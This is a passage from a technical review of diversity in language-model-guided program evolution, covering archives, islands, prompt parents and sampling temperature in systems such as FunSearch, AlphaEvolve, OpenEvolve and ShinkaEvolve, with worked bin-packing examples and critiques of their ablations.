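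The test also changes more than the separation between islands. With only one island there is nothing to reset, so the test removes the resets too. All programs go to that island, so it passes through the temperature cycle about ten times as often. A version with ten islands and no resets would show whether the benefit comes from keeping programs apart or from regularly replacing the weakest groups.

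The single-island version of FunSearch kept its clusters. No experiment separately tested the effect of the clusters, the falling temperature, or the preference for short programs.

Another experiment replaced FunSearch's language model with a set of random edits tuned by hand for the task, and kept the rest of the system. The results were better than the researchers had expected, but after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short of the maximum.

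## What do the archives in OpenELM and AlphaEvolve protect?

FunSearch keeps weak programs but almost never puts them in a prompt, because all the clusters on an island compete for the same two places in it. In a MAP-Elites archive, a new program has to beat only the program already in its cell. OpenELM uses this kind of archive, and AlphaEvolve uses an unpublished method inspired by it.

Such an archive protects a weak program only if the features distinguish it from stronger ones. It also can't protect kinds of programs that the search hasn't found yet.

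### Filling a small grid

Suppose we sort packing rules by program length and by the share of items that each rule puts in the fullest bin with enough room. That share is 100% for best fit, and we assume it is 70% for first fit and 40% for tight-fit rules. Splitting length into two ranges and the share into three gives a grid of six cells.

At each turn, MAP-Elites picks an occupied cell at random, and the model writes a changed version of the program in it, called the child. The evaluator scores the child, and the system measures the child's features to find its cell. The system stores the child there if the cell is empty or if the child scores higher than the program already in it. Otherwise, the system discards the child.

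A search might begin like this:

1. The seed program is best fit, *s* − *b*. It has one line and wastes 5.8%.
2. The model rewrites it as 2(*s* − *b*). This lands in the same cell with the same waste, so the system discards it.
3. The model writes first fit. It wastes 6.4%, more than best fit, but its cell is empty, so it stays.
4. The model adds a superfluous if-statement to best fit. The program now has several lines, so it goes into a new cell.
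5. The model writes a draft of the tight-fit rule with badly chosen thresholds. It wastes 7%, the most so far, but its cell is empty too.

| Program length | Under 50% of items in the fullest bin | 50% to 90% | Over 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | empty | First fit, 6.4% | Best fit, 5.8% |
| Several lines | Tight-fit draft, 7% | empty | Best fit with an extra check, 5.8% |

The draft is the worst of the four programs, but it has a one-in-four chance of being the next parent, the same as best fit. In FunSearch, where scores were bin counts, its cluster had at most a 0.3% chance. If one of the draft's children has better thresholds and wastes only 5.3%, that child replaces the draft in its cell and becomes the best program in the archive.

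Choosing parents at random wouldn't be enough to save the draft if the system still removed the worst program overall, as in the search that Corus and colleagues analysed. In MAP-Elites, best fit can have any number of children without replacing the draft, as long as those children land in other cells.

The drawback of this protection is that the search uses as many tries on each weak program as on the best one. The features can also separate programs that behave identically, which wastes cells. Here, two of the four occupied cells hold best fit, because a longer program counts as different even if it packs every item the same way.

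### Walking robots in 1,728 cells

In their 2022 experiments, Lehman and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve Python programs that build simulated two-dimensional robots. Each robot consists of point masses and springs, some of which expand and contract to make it move. Its score is the distance it travels over flat ground in a fixed time. The features are the robot's height, width and mass, each divided into 12 ranges, which gives 1,728 cells.

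The mutation operator was a model with 300 million parameters, trained on code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and usually attach a short message to each change. The model learned to predict the change from the original file and the message, so it could be steered during the search by supplying a message. In 40% of cases the message described a change to the function that builds the robot, in 30% a change to its parameters, and in 30% a small change.

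Each run started from one hand-written program and tried 1,024,000 changes, or about 590 per cell. Lehman and colleagues made three runs from each of four seed programs, and nearly all the seeds led to an almost full grid. The slowest seed built its robot from a single square. Heavy robots need many connected squares, which in practice requires a loop or functions that build on one another. In some runs this code took a long time to appear, and the heavy cells stayed empty until it did.

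Retraining the model on changes that the archive had accepted in earlier runs helped a lot. The retrained model reached more cells, and more of its changes produced working programs. Training a model on its own successes could narrow its proposals, but here the archive also accepted changes that produced a robot with a new shape, however slow.

A full grid can still lack variety in how its robots move. The features describe a robot's body, not how it moves, so a steady walker and a chaotic one of the same size compete for the same cell, and the one that travels farther on flat ground wins. Robots from the seed that arranged its masses in a circle scored best on average, but they tended to rely on chaotic movements that seemed suited only to flat ground, while robots from the other seeds moved more predictably. Lehman and colleagues left the circular seed's robots out of their later work for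 this reason.

That later work shows that they wanted variety because they needed examples for training another model to write robot programs, not one excellent robot. They collected 280,000 programs from nine runs, counting every program that had ever entered an archive and reached at least half the best score known for its cell. The nine archives together could hold only 15,552 programs at a time, so better ones had since replaced most of the 280,000.

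The main experiments vary the seed and the mutation model but always use MAP-Elites, so they don't show how much variety a search without its archive would have found.

OpenELM, an open-source library from the research group CarperAI, made the method available to other researchers. It prompts ordinary language models, so users don't need a model trained specially on code changes. Lehman and colleagues had already found that such models, given suitable prompts, fixed planted bugs better than their own model did. OpenELM also added other versions of MAP-Elites and new tasks, such as programming puzzles.

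### AlphaEvolve's unpublished database

The archive in *Evolution through Large Models* is simple enough to rebuild from its description, but AlphaEvolve's can't be rebuilt from the white paper that introduced the system. That paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), describes the database's algorithm in one sentence, as drawing on both MAP-Elites and islands. It doesn't name the features, give the number of cells or islands, or explain when one program replaces another.

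Later sources add little. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a paper on speeding up calculations on encrypted data, gives program length and code complexity as examples of the diversity measures. Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, current as of October 2026, mentions that the system restarts islands but gives no details and lists no setting for the grid.

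An archive can only protect programs that reach it. AlphaEvolve lets users set up tests of increasing difficulty, and a program that does poorly on the easy ones doesn't go on to the harder ones. This saves computing time, but it could also eliminate an early version of a good idea before it competes for a cell in the archive.

Novikov and colleagues show a program, developed over 15 mutations, that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. If each mutation improved on the best score so far, a search that always edits its best program could also have found it. If some mutations made the program worse at first, the database had to keep those versions in use. The published example shows the combined changes but not the score after each mutation, so readers can't tell from it which happened.

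### Several scores and varied instructions

AlphaEvolve can also optimize several scores at once. Novikov and colleagues report that this often improves the one score of interest. They suggest that programs which do well on different scores have different structures, and that showing the model such programs makes its proposals more varied.

The cloud service applies this idea by using the Pareto frontier to choose parents. The frontier is the set of programs that no other program beats on one score without losing on another. Suppose best fit wastes 5.8% on a standard benchmark and 3.9% on Weibull item sizes, while a tight-fit draft wastes 7% and 2%. Neither is better on both, so both are on the frontier. If the standard benchmark were the only score, the draft would be the worse program.

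Extra scores don't protect a new idea whose first version is worse on every score, whereas an empty cell in a grid would accept it. They also lose their effect if there are too many, because almost every program is then best on at least one. Google Cloud recommends three to five scores.

AlphaEvolve also varies its instructions. Users can write several versions of part of the prompt, and the system picks one at random each time. The model can also write its own instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate database. These methods change the mutation operator, not the archive. They could matter a great deal, but Gurkan and colleagues' mutation chains showed that an instruction's effect is hard to predict from its wording, so varied instructions don't guarantee varied programs.

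### What AlphaEvolve's ablations tested

An ablation removes one component of a system to measure how much it contributes. Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, with three runs per version. The first task was to find faster ways to multiply matrices, and the second was the kissing number problem, which is to find how many balls can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping.

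| Version | Tasks | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution: the model always gets the initial program | Both | All progress from earlier programs, along with their variety |
| No context in the prompt | Both | Background information on the problem |
| No evolved instructions | Matrix multiplication | Better instructions as well as more varied ones |
| Only one function can change | Matrix multiplication | Improvements to the rest of the code |
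| One small model only | Matrix multiplication | The stronger model as well as the mixture |

Every version did worse than the complete system, but none isolates the methods for keeping programs diverse. The version without evolution comes closest because it removes the database. Its poor results show that building on earlier programs helps, but that would also be true if the database held only the single best program. The small-model test doesn't isolate diversity either. Novikov and colleagues credit the mixture of models with producing highly diverse samples, but removing the larger model also removes the model that writes the best programs.

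A test of the archive would keep evolution but replace the grid and islands with a plain list of the highest-scoring programs. The single-island version of FunSearch was closer to this test than anything in the AlphaEvolve white paper.

### A concrete version in OpenEvolve

OpenEvolve, the open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, shows more clearly how a grid can work with islands. *RankEvolve* used it to improve the formulas that search engines use to rank documents. Each of three islands had its own 12 × 12 grid, with code length on one axis and edit distance from the rest of the population on the other. A program entered a cell if the cell was empty or if the program scored strictly higher than the occupant. Every 20 steps, the top 15% of each island's programs migrated to the neighbouring islands, but no program could migrate twice.

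The features can differ between set-ups. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* also used OpenEvolve, but its second feature was distance between code embeddings instead of edit distance.

OpenEvolve chooses parents differently from the original MAP-Elites. At each step in RankEvolve, the system randomly picked one of three ways to draw a parent: uniformly from the whole island, from an archive of the best programs, or from the island with a preference for high scores. The first method still let weak programs become parents, but the other two restored some of the selection pressure that the grid removes.

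The three grids had 432 cells in total, and the longest run took only 300 steps. That is less than one new program per cell, compared with about 590 in the robot experiments. If the programs spread out, they hardly ever compete, and the grid does little more than label them. If they bunch together in a few cells, the grid is mostly empty and preserves only a few kinds of program.

A limit on the total number of programs can weaken the protection further. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenEvolve's limit is 70 and that, when the database is full, OpenEvolve ranks the programs by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. Insofar as the ranking depends on score, programs in different cells compete again, and a weak program can be deleted even if nothing better has entered its cell.

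ThetaEvolve, which builds on OpenEvolve, raised the database limit to 10,000 programs. Wang and colleagues found that the larger database led to better final results as the search got longer. Diversity is one possible reason, but a larger database also holds more versions of good programs, so the result doesn't show that keeping unusual programs caused the improvement.

### Differences that the features miss

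Code length and edit distance describe a program's text, not its design principle. Suppose a tight-fit draft and a wordy version of best fit have the same length and are equally far from the rest of the population. They then share a cell, and the archive keeps best fit because its 5.8% is lower than the draft's 7%, losing its only tight-fit rule. Versions of best fit with longer variable names or extra checks can fill many other cells, so the grid can look diverse even when every program in it uses the same design principle.

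Distance from the population is an especially weak feature because it doesn't record how a program differs from the population. Two programs can be equally unlike the population and have nothing in common with each other, yet the grid may place them in the same cell.

*Pareto-Grid-Guided Large Language Models for Fast and High-Quality Heuristics Design* (2025) compared four ways of grouping programs by their underlying logic, using programs whose wording and style were deliberately varied. A language model that read the code came closest to the true groups. Grouping by performance produced much less coherent groups, and syntax-tree similarity did little to separate the groups. The paper itself proposed the language-model method, so the test may favour it. Still, the syntax-tree result fits the examples in which programs with different skeletons follow the same rule.

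*SeaEvo* (2026) describes each program's strategy in plain language and groups the archive by these descriptions instead of by code features. Adding SeaEvo improved existing systems in most settings, especially on open-ended tasks. However, SeaEvo also detects overused strategies and picks inspiration programs that behave differently from the parent, so the grouping may not account for all of the improvement.

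Even with better features, an archive's cells for undiscovered ideas stay empty. *TurboEvolve* (2026) addresses this by starting its islands with programs from outside collections. That can introduce kinds of program that the model would rarely write, but only if somebody has already written them.

### Building niches

Niching, an older idea from evolutionary computation, divides a population into groups of similar candidates, called niches, so that candidates compete mainly with others like them. It covers many methods, including MAP-Elites. Niching is difficult to apply to programs because it is hard to decide which ones are similar. Code has no natural coordinates such as the height and width of a robot.

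*Partition to Evolve* presents PartEvo, a method that uses features of the programs to form niches and then lets the niches cooperate in the search. PartEvo did better than FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics on test problems and real optimisation tasks. On resource scheduling, the algorithms it produced improved on widely used ones by up to 90.1%.

The 90.1% figure is the largest improvement over conventional scheduling algorithms, not over other searches guided by language models. PartEvo also uses more advanced prompting than competing methods. Its results show that a search with niches can work well, but not how much the niches contribute. Measuring that would require comparing PartEvo with a version that has the same prompts but no niches.

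### Rejecting near-duplicates

A system can also reject near-copies before evaluating them. ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, compares the embedding of each new program's changeable part with those of the other programs on the same island (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, *ShinkaEvolve*, 2025). If the highest similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model can then judge whether the new program is meaningfully different. If it isn't, the system rejects it.

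Rejecting near-copies requires extra model calls. If a share *r* of all proposals are near-copies and the system keeps sampling until it gets something else, each accepted program takes 1/(1 − *r*) calls on average, or five calls when *r* = 0.8. The extra calls are worthwhile if evaluating a program takes an hour, but not if it takes a second.

ShinkaEvolve also favours parents with few children. A program with score *F* and *N* children gets the weight

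*w* = *σ*(*λ*(*F* − *F*_med)) / (1 + *N*),

where *F*_med is the median score on the island, *λ* sets the selection pressure, and *σ* is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at the median. A top program with nine children therefore has a weight of at most 0.1, while a median program without children has a weight of 0.5 and is at least five times as likely to be chosen. The rule counts the children of each program separately, though. Every new version of best fit starts with none, so a large family can still supply most of the parents. The filter helps here because it keeps out versions that are nearly identical.

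Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting programs by similarity alone improved the results substantially, and adding the language-model judge helped only slightly. They conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective measure of novelty. The test supports the narrower conclusion that avoiding near-copies made better use of a limited number of evaluations on this problem. It doesn't show that the accepted programs used different ideas.

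Filtering programs by a similarity threshold can reject useful changes and let through redundant ones. Changing a tight-fit threshold from 7 to 6 barely alters the code, so the filter might reject the change even if it saves bins. A thoroughly reworded version of best fit might pass, since embeddings also reflect wording. ThetaEvolve penalises only programs that are identical apart from comments, which avoids wrongly rejecting small improvements but lets through almost any rewording.

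ShinkaEvolve's results on ten programming contests suggest that a search can avoid near-copies and still stay close to one idea. Lange and colleagues started from good solutions written by another AI system, ALE-Agent, and ran 50 generations per problem. Scores rose by about 2.3% on average, but the programs mostly stayed close to their starting algorithms. The best human solutions showed that much larger improvements were still possible on many of the problems.

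In one contest, the task was to draw a polygon enclosing as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ShinkaEvolve sped up the existing program by storing fish counts and added a move that shifts the nearest edge when a fish is on the wrong side. These changes would have raised the solution from fifth place to second, but they kept the original search method. In another contest, ShinkaEvolve replaced the main method, so the starting program didn't always determine the outcome.

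## How do the programs in the prompt shape the next ones?

The prompt includes only a small selection of the archive's programs at each step, so the search can keep producing one kind of program even when the archive holds many. In the formal description in *EvoX* (2026), the search strategy picks a parent, a type of change and a set of inspiration programs, and the model writes the next candidate from these.

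Suppose an archive holds ten families of packing rules in equal numbers, so the effective number of families is 10. If every prompt contains two versions of best fit, each of the other nine families has no influence on new programs until it appears in a prompt.

If a FunSearch-style prompt shows *s* − *b* and 2(*s* − *b*) and asks for the next version, the model is likely to write 3(*s* − *b*) or (*s* − *b*)³, which pack every item exactly as best fit does. If the second program is instead a tight-fit draft, the model could combine the two into a rule that neither parent contains. That rule would pick the fullest bin if the remaining gap would be tiny, and otherwise avoid gaps too small for any later item. Different parents make a new kind of rule possible but don't guarantee it, because the model could also ignore one program and tidy up the other.

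### How many parents should a prompt contain?

Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, ran an early test of how the number of parents affects the children. Their operator lists a few parents in the prompt and lets the model continue the list, without needing an instruction to change anything.

The first test used strings of six binary digits, such as 011000, as the parents in the prompt. The model was Pythia, with 800 million parameters, and the next three lines it wrote counted as children. As the number of parents rose, the share of valid children approached 100%. The number of new strings peaked at four parents, and with five the model copied a parent more often. The test measured validity and diversity, not scores. Only 64 such strings exist, so the peak at four is weak evidence about the best number of parents for real programs.

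Meyerson and colleagues explain the operator by comparing it to a classical method, the estimation of distribution algorithm. In its simplest form, this method counts how often each digit occurs at each position among the parents and samples children with the same frequencies. If three of four parents start with 1, about three quarters of the children do too. As the researchers added parents, the probabilities that the language model gave to each digit became more similar to these frequencies.

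This comparison suggests why similar programs in the prompt lead to similar new ones. If all four parents start with 1, the simple classical method never produces a 0 in that position again. A language model still can, because it also draws on its training, but the examples make a 1 more likely.

A small search for the string of ten ones may show the same problem. The language model's populations had higher average scores than those of a classical crossover operator, but they reached the target in 16 of 20 runs, while the classical populations reached it in all 20. That could happen if the language model's populations became uniform before they had a 1 in every position. The classical version also flipped digits at random, which can bring back a lost 1. Meyerson and colleagues measured only scores here, so this explanation is a guess.

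Another experiment evolved Python programs for the walking robots that Lehman and colleagues had used, with one, two or three parents per prompt. The parents came from randomly chosen cells of a MAP-Elites archive, and each version of the search used 10,000 model outputs. More parents generally increased both the number of filled cells, which measures diversity, and the sum of the best scores across all cells, which also reflects quality.

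The test doesn't show that variety among the parents caused the gain. A second parent also helps the model write valid programs by giving it another example of one. In a version of the test where the prompt didn't end with the new program's opening line, prompts with a single parent produced no valid children. Because the parents came from different cells, prompts with three parents were also usually both longer and more varied.

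More varied parents aren't always better, either. In another test, Meyerson and colleagues rewrote three gloomy quotations to sound more positive, again with a MAP-Elites archive and three parents per prompt. Parents from nearby cells did better than parents from random cells on one quotation, and the difference wasn't significant on the other two.

*Algorithm Discovery With LLMs* (2025), which trains the model during a FunSearch-style search, reports that putting more programs in the prompt did not considerably improve scores. If the extra programs come from the same few families, they may add little that isn't already in the prompt.

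### When the search's own history gets in the way

Many systems also put a record of earlier attempts in the prompt so that the model can learn from them. *PACEvolve* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a record can trap a search. In its basic system, which added a summary of every attempt to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro searched for an oscillator's equation of motion. Runs that didn't find an accurate formula in the first few of their 1,000 iterations usually stayed stuck until the end.

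Yan and colleagues suspect that the summaries led the model to propose more formulas like those it had already tried. Most attempts fail, so the prompt fills with failures. A list of failed variants may be meant as a warning, but it also gives the model many examples of the same idea.

Stuck runs alone don't prove that the programs in the prompt shape the next ones, since a search can get stuck without any history in the prompt. Some support comes from ordinary conversations with language models. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) compared replies written with and without the model's own earlier replies in the prompt, and found cases in which old errors or habits of style carried over, even with GPT-5.2. These are selected examples, so they show that the effect exists but not how common it is in program search.

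The first of PACEvolve's three remedies is to prune the history. The system stores general ideas separately from the experiments that test them, and a language model checks whether each proposed idea is new or a variant of an old one. When an idea has too many experiments, the system replaces them with a short summary. When there are too many ideas, the model discards the least promising. A separate log of past attempts lets the system catch repeats without keeping every failure in the main prompt.

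The second remedy is to go back to an earlier state when progress slows. If *s*ₜ is the best error at step *t* and *r* is the target, the relative progress of an improvement is

*R*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *s*ₜ) / (*s*ₜ₋₁ − *r*),

and without an improvement it is zero. With a target of zero, a drop from 0.10 to 0.08 counts as 0.2, and so does a drop from 0.0010 to 0.0008. The system smooths these values into a momentum,

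*m*ₜ = *β* *m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *β*) *R*ₜ.

If *β* is 0.9, for example, thirty steps without an improvement reduce the momentum to about 4% of its earlier value. Once the momentum falls below a threshold, the search returns to an earlier state, usually one from near the start, and drops everything added to the prompt since then. Unlike FunSearch's resets, which happen at fixed time intervals, these happen only when a search has stalled.

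The third remedy applies to searches with several islands. A stalled island can either backtrack or combine its work with another island's, depending on how much progress each has made. Backtracking is more likely if both have closed only 10% of the gap to the target, while combining is more likely if both have closed 90%.

The next table compares PACEvolve with two other systems on the oscillator task, using ten runs of each. The figures are base-10 logarithms of the error, so lower is better, and −6 means an error of one millionth.

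| System | Best run | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | −7.11 | −5.40 | −4.02 |
| ShinkaEvolve | −6.35 | −5.35 | −3.42 |
| PACEvolve, one island | −8.23 | −5.87 | −4.71 |
| PACEvolve, two islands | −8.24 | −6.11 | −4.73 |

On average, the two-island version's error was about a fifth of OpenEvolve's. But the error in its worst run was more than 3,000 times the error in its best, so ten runs give only a rough estimate of the advantage.

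To see what each remedy contributed, Yan and colleagues added the remedies to the basic system one after another, again with ten runs per version. Pruning improved the average and the best runs, but the worst runs still made little progress. They note that pruning removes only weak ideas, so if the best idea so far is a dead end, it stays in the prompt and keeps influencing the model.

Going back to earlier states eliminated the very poor runs but made the best ones slightly worse, since it left less time for refining good formulas. Adding the choice between going back and combining islands then improved the average. Because the remedies were added in a fixed order, the experiment doesn't show how well the second or third would work alone.

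This ablation measured only the final error, so it supports the claim that a long, unpruned history hurts the search, but not specifically the claim that the history makes proposals more alike. Pruning also shortens prompts and removes misleading results, which could help even if the proposals were no more varied.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) measured diversity as searches went on, within a moving window of 15 programs on most tasks. Diversity eventually collapsed in high-scoring runs too, so a search can narrow even without failing early.

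### Choosing parents that differ

Another remedy is to choose the programs in the prompt for their variety. *VendiEvolve* uses diversity measures both to monitor for collapse and to keep programs with different meanings in the prompts.

The Vendi score measures how much the programs in a prompt differ. A prompt with two programs scores 1.0 if they are identical and 2.0 if they have nothing in common. At a similarity of 0.8 it scores about 1.4, and at 0.5 about 1.8. The score ignores quality, so a system that maximised it alone would favour unusual programs even if they produced poor packings.

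*VendiEvolve* reports better final performance on circle packing when such diversity measures supplement the usual selection methods. Its second task, generating 3D objects, was evaluated qualitatively, and the search preserved useful intermediate structures. The study therefore used diversity measures as well as final performance. Because only one task was scored numerically, the study can't show how widely the method works.

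Yu, Yang and Fan (2026), in *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, tested a similar remedy on ReEvo. They found that ReEvo's written advice helps it refine good programs but also tends to keep it elaborating on a few of them. This seems plausible, since advice drawn from comparing two best-fit rules will mostly be about improving best fit.

Their remedy compares programs by their scores on each training problem. Suppose two versions of best fit both score 0.9 on one problem and 0.6 on another, while a tight-fit rule scores 0.6 and 0.9. All three average 0.75, but when their scores are plotted as points, the two best-fit rules are 0 apart and the tight-fit rule is 0.42 from both. FunSearch's clusters group only programs with exactly equal scores, but this distance also places a slightly retuned rule close to the original. The system favors pairs of parents that score well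 and are far apart. It also keeps some of the best programs in the population and fills the remaining places by weighing each program's score against the variety it adds.

Yu and colleagues tested this on planning routes for vehicles that must pick up and deliver goods within set times. Their score, the quality-yield index, is the harmonic mean of the share of problems with a valid solution and the average quality of those solutions, measured by how close they come to the best known cost. If a program solves 80% of the problems with an average quality of 0.6, its index is 2 · 0.8 · 0.6 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.69.

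The remedy raised ReEvo's index by about 0.2, more than it helped either of two other systems. That gain is large compared with ReEvo's averages without it, which were 0.56 on the training problems and 0.30 on the test problems. The gain would be much clearer on the training problems, where ReEvo's scores over three runs had a spread of 0.04, than on the test problems, where the spread was 0.15.

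The comparison measured the final score, not diversity. It also changed how both parents and survivors were chosen, so the gain may not come from the prompts alone. Yu and colleagues tested a second upgrade, which gave ReEvo an extra model that wrote code to diagnose weak solutions. The score hardly improved, so a lack of feedback was probably not the main problem, which makes a lack of variety more likely. But ReEvo also improved when the search could evolve the method for building initial routes, which suggests that its narrow choice of parents wasn't its only limitation.

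### When to start afresh, change one program or combine several

A prompt can also contain no earlier program. Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, analyse how to divide a limited number of model calls among writing a new program, changing one parent, and combining several parents. They prove theorems about simplified searches and run no experiments with language models. Their results concern the best score a search can reach, and they measure diversity by the number of candidates the search keeps available.

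In their simplest model, quality is a single number. A fresh program's quality is a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A changed program has quality *μx* + *σ*_M *Z*, where *x* is the parent's quality and *Z* is a new draw from the same curve. The factor *μ* tells how much of the parent's quality survives the change, and *σ*_M how much the results vary. Combining parents of quality *x* and *y* gives *λ*₁*x* + *λ*₂*y* + *σ*_R *Z*. The outcome depends on

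*α* = min{1, (1 − *μ*)/*σ*_M, (1 − *λ*₁ − *λ*₂)/*σ*_R}.

| Value of *α* | Best quality after spending a budget of *n* |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Grows very slowly, like √(2 ln *n*)/*α* |
| 0 | Grows in proportion to *n* |
| Below 0 | Grows exponentially |

The best of a thousand programs written from scratch has a quality of about 3.2 on average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. If changes preserve the parent's quality on average (*μ* = 1) and *σ*_M is 1, always changing the best program so far raises the best quality by about 0.4 per call, to about 400 after a thousand calls. But if changes lose half the parent's quality on average and their results vary little (*μ* = 0.5 and *σ*_M = 0.4), changing programs is no better in the long run than writing new ones from scratch.

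In this model, building on the best program is worthwhile as long as children are about as good as their parents. Diversity doesn't help, though, because programs can improve in only one direction. The model also lets quality grow without limit, whereas a packing rule can't reduce waste below zero.

In a second model, candidates are points in a plane and the search can make three kinds of call. A fresh call nearly always gives the point (0, 0) and only rarely (1, 0). Combining two points gives their midpoint, so the search can move from (1, 0) to (1/2, 0), then (1/4, 0), and so on. Changing a point raises it. The only peak is at a height of 1/2 above one of these midpoints. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that any search that gets within 10% of the best achievable score must, at least half the time, make substantial use of all three kinds of call.

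In bin packing, a fresh call might supply the first tight-fit rule. A call that combines programs might then join a rule that has a good lower threshold with one that has a good upper threshold, and further calls would tune the result. Extra calls of one kind can't always replace calls of another kind. For example, a thousand calls that modify best fit may never introduce the second threshold.

The third model shows when diversity is necessary. The search has to construct a hidden string of *n* zeros and ones. Each fresh call gives a random clue, which tells whether a certain selection of the digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Combining two clues gives a third that follows from them. If the search can keep only *w* clues at a time, the number of calls it needs is, up to a constant factor,

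*w* + 2^(*n* − *w*).

For a string of 20 digits, the formula gives 21 with room for 20 clues, 1,034 with room for 10, and 32,773 with room for 5. The clues must also be independent, because ten copies of one clue are no more useful than a single copy.

Each combination uses only two clues, so a small prompt is enough in this model as long as the search draws on the whole store over time. If the search always picks the same two clues, it can produce only what follows from them, however many others it has stored.

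Summaries can't replace the stored clues in this problem. Brandenberger and colleagues prove that a search with less than a fixed fraction of *n*² bits of memory almost certainly fails unless it makes exponentially many calls. This doesn't contradict PACEvolve's use of summaries, because random clues have no redundancy to remove, while one sentence may be enough to describe fifty failed versions of the same formula.

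These results are harder to apply to a real search, because nobody knows its values of *μ* and *σ*_M in advance. A system could estimate them from its own records by comparing children with their parents. If changes to the best program still improve it, the system can keep making them. If those changes have stopped helping and the archive has programs that do well on different test problems, combining those programs is a sensible next step. If all the archived programs share one design principle, only a new one is likely to help.

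However, a fresh call may still repeat an old idea, such as best fit. In one test by Meyerson and colleagues, a model wrote descriptions for an image generator, aiming to make the pictures as red, green or blue as possible. Without any examples in the prompt, its results soon stopped improving. Even randomly chosen descriptions written by people eventually did better, because they were more varied.

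*LEVI* (2026) tries to get more variety from fresh calls by showing the model earlier programs as approaches to avoid. It creates its starting programs one at a time. Each prompt includes the programs written so far and instructs the model to identify the algorithm each one uses, then write a program with a fundamentally different algorithm. The prompt explicitly rules out changing constants or rearranging the existing code. Such instructions may not be enough, since the models in Wang and colleagues' paraphrasing tests still fell into cycles when the prompt required a different text.

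## Do higher temperature or several models prevent collapse?

Raising the sampling temperature and mixing several models both make a mutation operator's output more varied, but neither has reliably prevented collapse. Higher temperatures produce more distinct candidates without clearly producing more design principles. The evidence for mixing models is somewhat better, but most of it comes from one programming game.

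### What sampling temperature changes

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ. At sampling temperature *T*, the chance of choosing that token is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Any other temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. This is equivalent to dividing each token score by *T* before applying the softmax function. FunSearch picks clusters with the same softmax formula, using program scores instead of token scores.

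Suppose a model's prompt contains two versions of best fit and asks for a new packing rule. For the next token, the model gives a 90% chance to one that begins best fit, 9% to one that begins the same formula with a different variable name, and 1% to "if", which could begin a tight-fit rule. A temperature of 1.3 raises each probability to the power 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which gives 0.922, 0.157 and 0.029. Dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 83%, 14% and 3%.

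| Temperature | Best fit | Best fit, renamed | "if" | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 96% | 4% | 0.2% | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.4 |
| 1.3 | 83% | 14% | 3% | 1.7 |

Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 makes "if" more than twice as likely. But about three quarters of the probability lost by the first option goes to a renamed copy of the same rule, and even "if" may only begin a version of best fit with an unnecessary check. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on automated reasoning, describes high temperatures as a way to reach rarer and more varied programs. The text of the programs does become rarer and more varied, but much of the extra variety can be in names and constants.

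A new design principle usually needs several unusual choices that fit together. If three independent choices each have a 1% chance at a temperature of 1, all three occur together once in a million tries. A temperature of 1.3 raises this to about once in 56,000, which is still rare.

The extra randomness also affects all the tokens that have to be right. Suppose a program contains 200 such tokens, and at temperature 1 each has a 0.1% chance of being replaced by one that breaks the program. At temperature 1.3, that chance rises to 0.49%, and the share of working programs falls from 82% to 37%. For a program with only 20 such tokens, the share falls from 98% to 91%.

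### Temperature tests in program search

Few studies seem to have varied the sampling temperature in a program search. Four that did so measured scores or the number of working programs, not how many design principles the search explored.

The usual temperature is already fairly high. According to *SimpleEvol* (2026), FunSearch and Evolution of Heuristics use a temperature of 1.0 by default, and ReEvo adds 0.3 when it writes its first programs. Some models become unstable at temperatures above 1.0, and others, such as o3-mini, don't allow them.

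In one test, raising the temperature to 1.0 broke most of the programs. Mhapsekar, Contreras and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, evolved C++ programs that decide what a processor should discard when its cache is full. They had gpt-oss-20b write 100 programs at each of four temperatures from 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.7, more than 60 of the programs beat MockingJay, a strong published method. At 1.0, only about ten had a hit rate (the share of requests that the cache can serve) above zero. They conclude that temperature widens the choice of tokens but not of mechanisms, though they didn't count the mechanisms at each temperature.

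Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Being Difficult*, found the opposite effect on scores. They used FunSearch to write programs that generate bin-packing problems on which the best-fit heuristic uses many more bins than necessary when the items arrive in random order. With GPT-4.1 mini, higher temperatures improved the best scores over 30 trials. They attribute this to more diverse samples, but they plotted only the best score so far, not diversity.

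The two results can both be right. A search keeps its best programs, so a wider spread can help even when the average program gets worse. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1 nano reached a slightly better best score than the larger GPT-4.1 mini in the same study, although its recent samples were worse on average. Program length may matter too. A program that returns a list of item sizes can be a few lines long, while a cache policy has to define several functions correctly, so random errors are more likely to break it.

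Changing the temperature during the search hasn't clearly helped either. *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes* (2025) used a FunSearch-style system to find sets of bit strings that stay distinguishable after some bits are lost. Gradually lowering the sampling temperature produced slightly more working programs but didn't make the search more efficient than a fixed temperature did.

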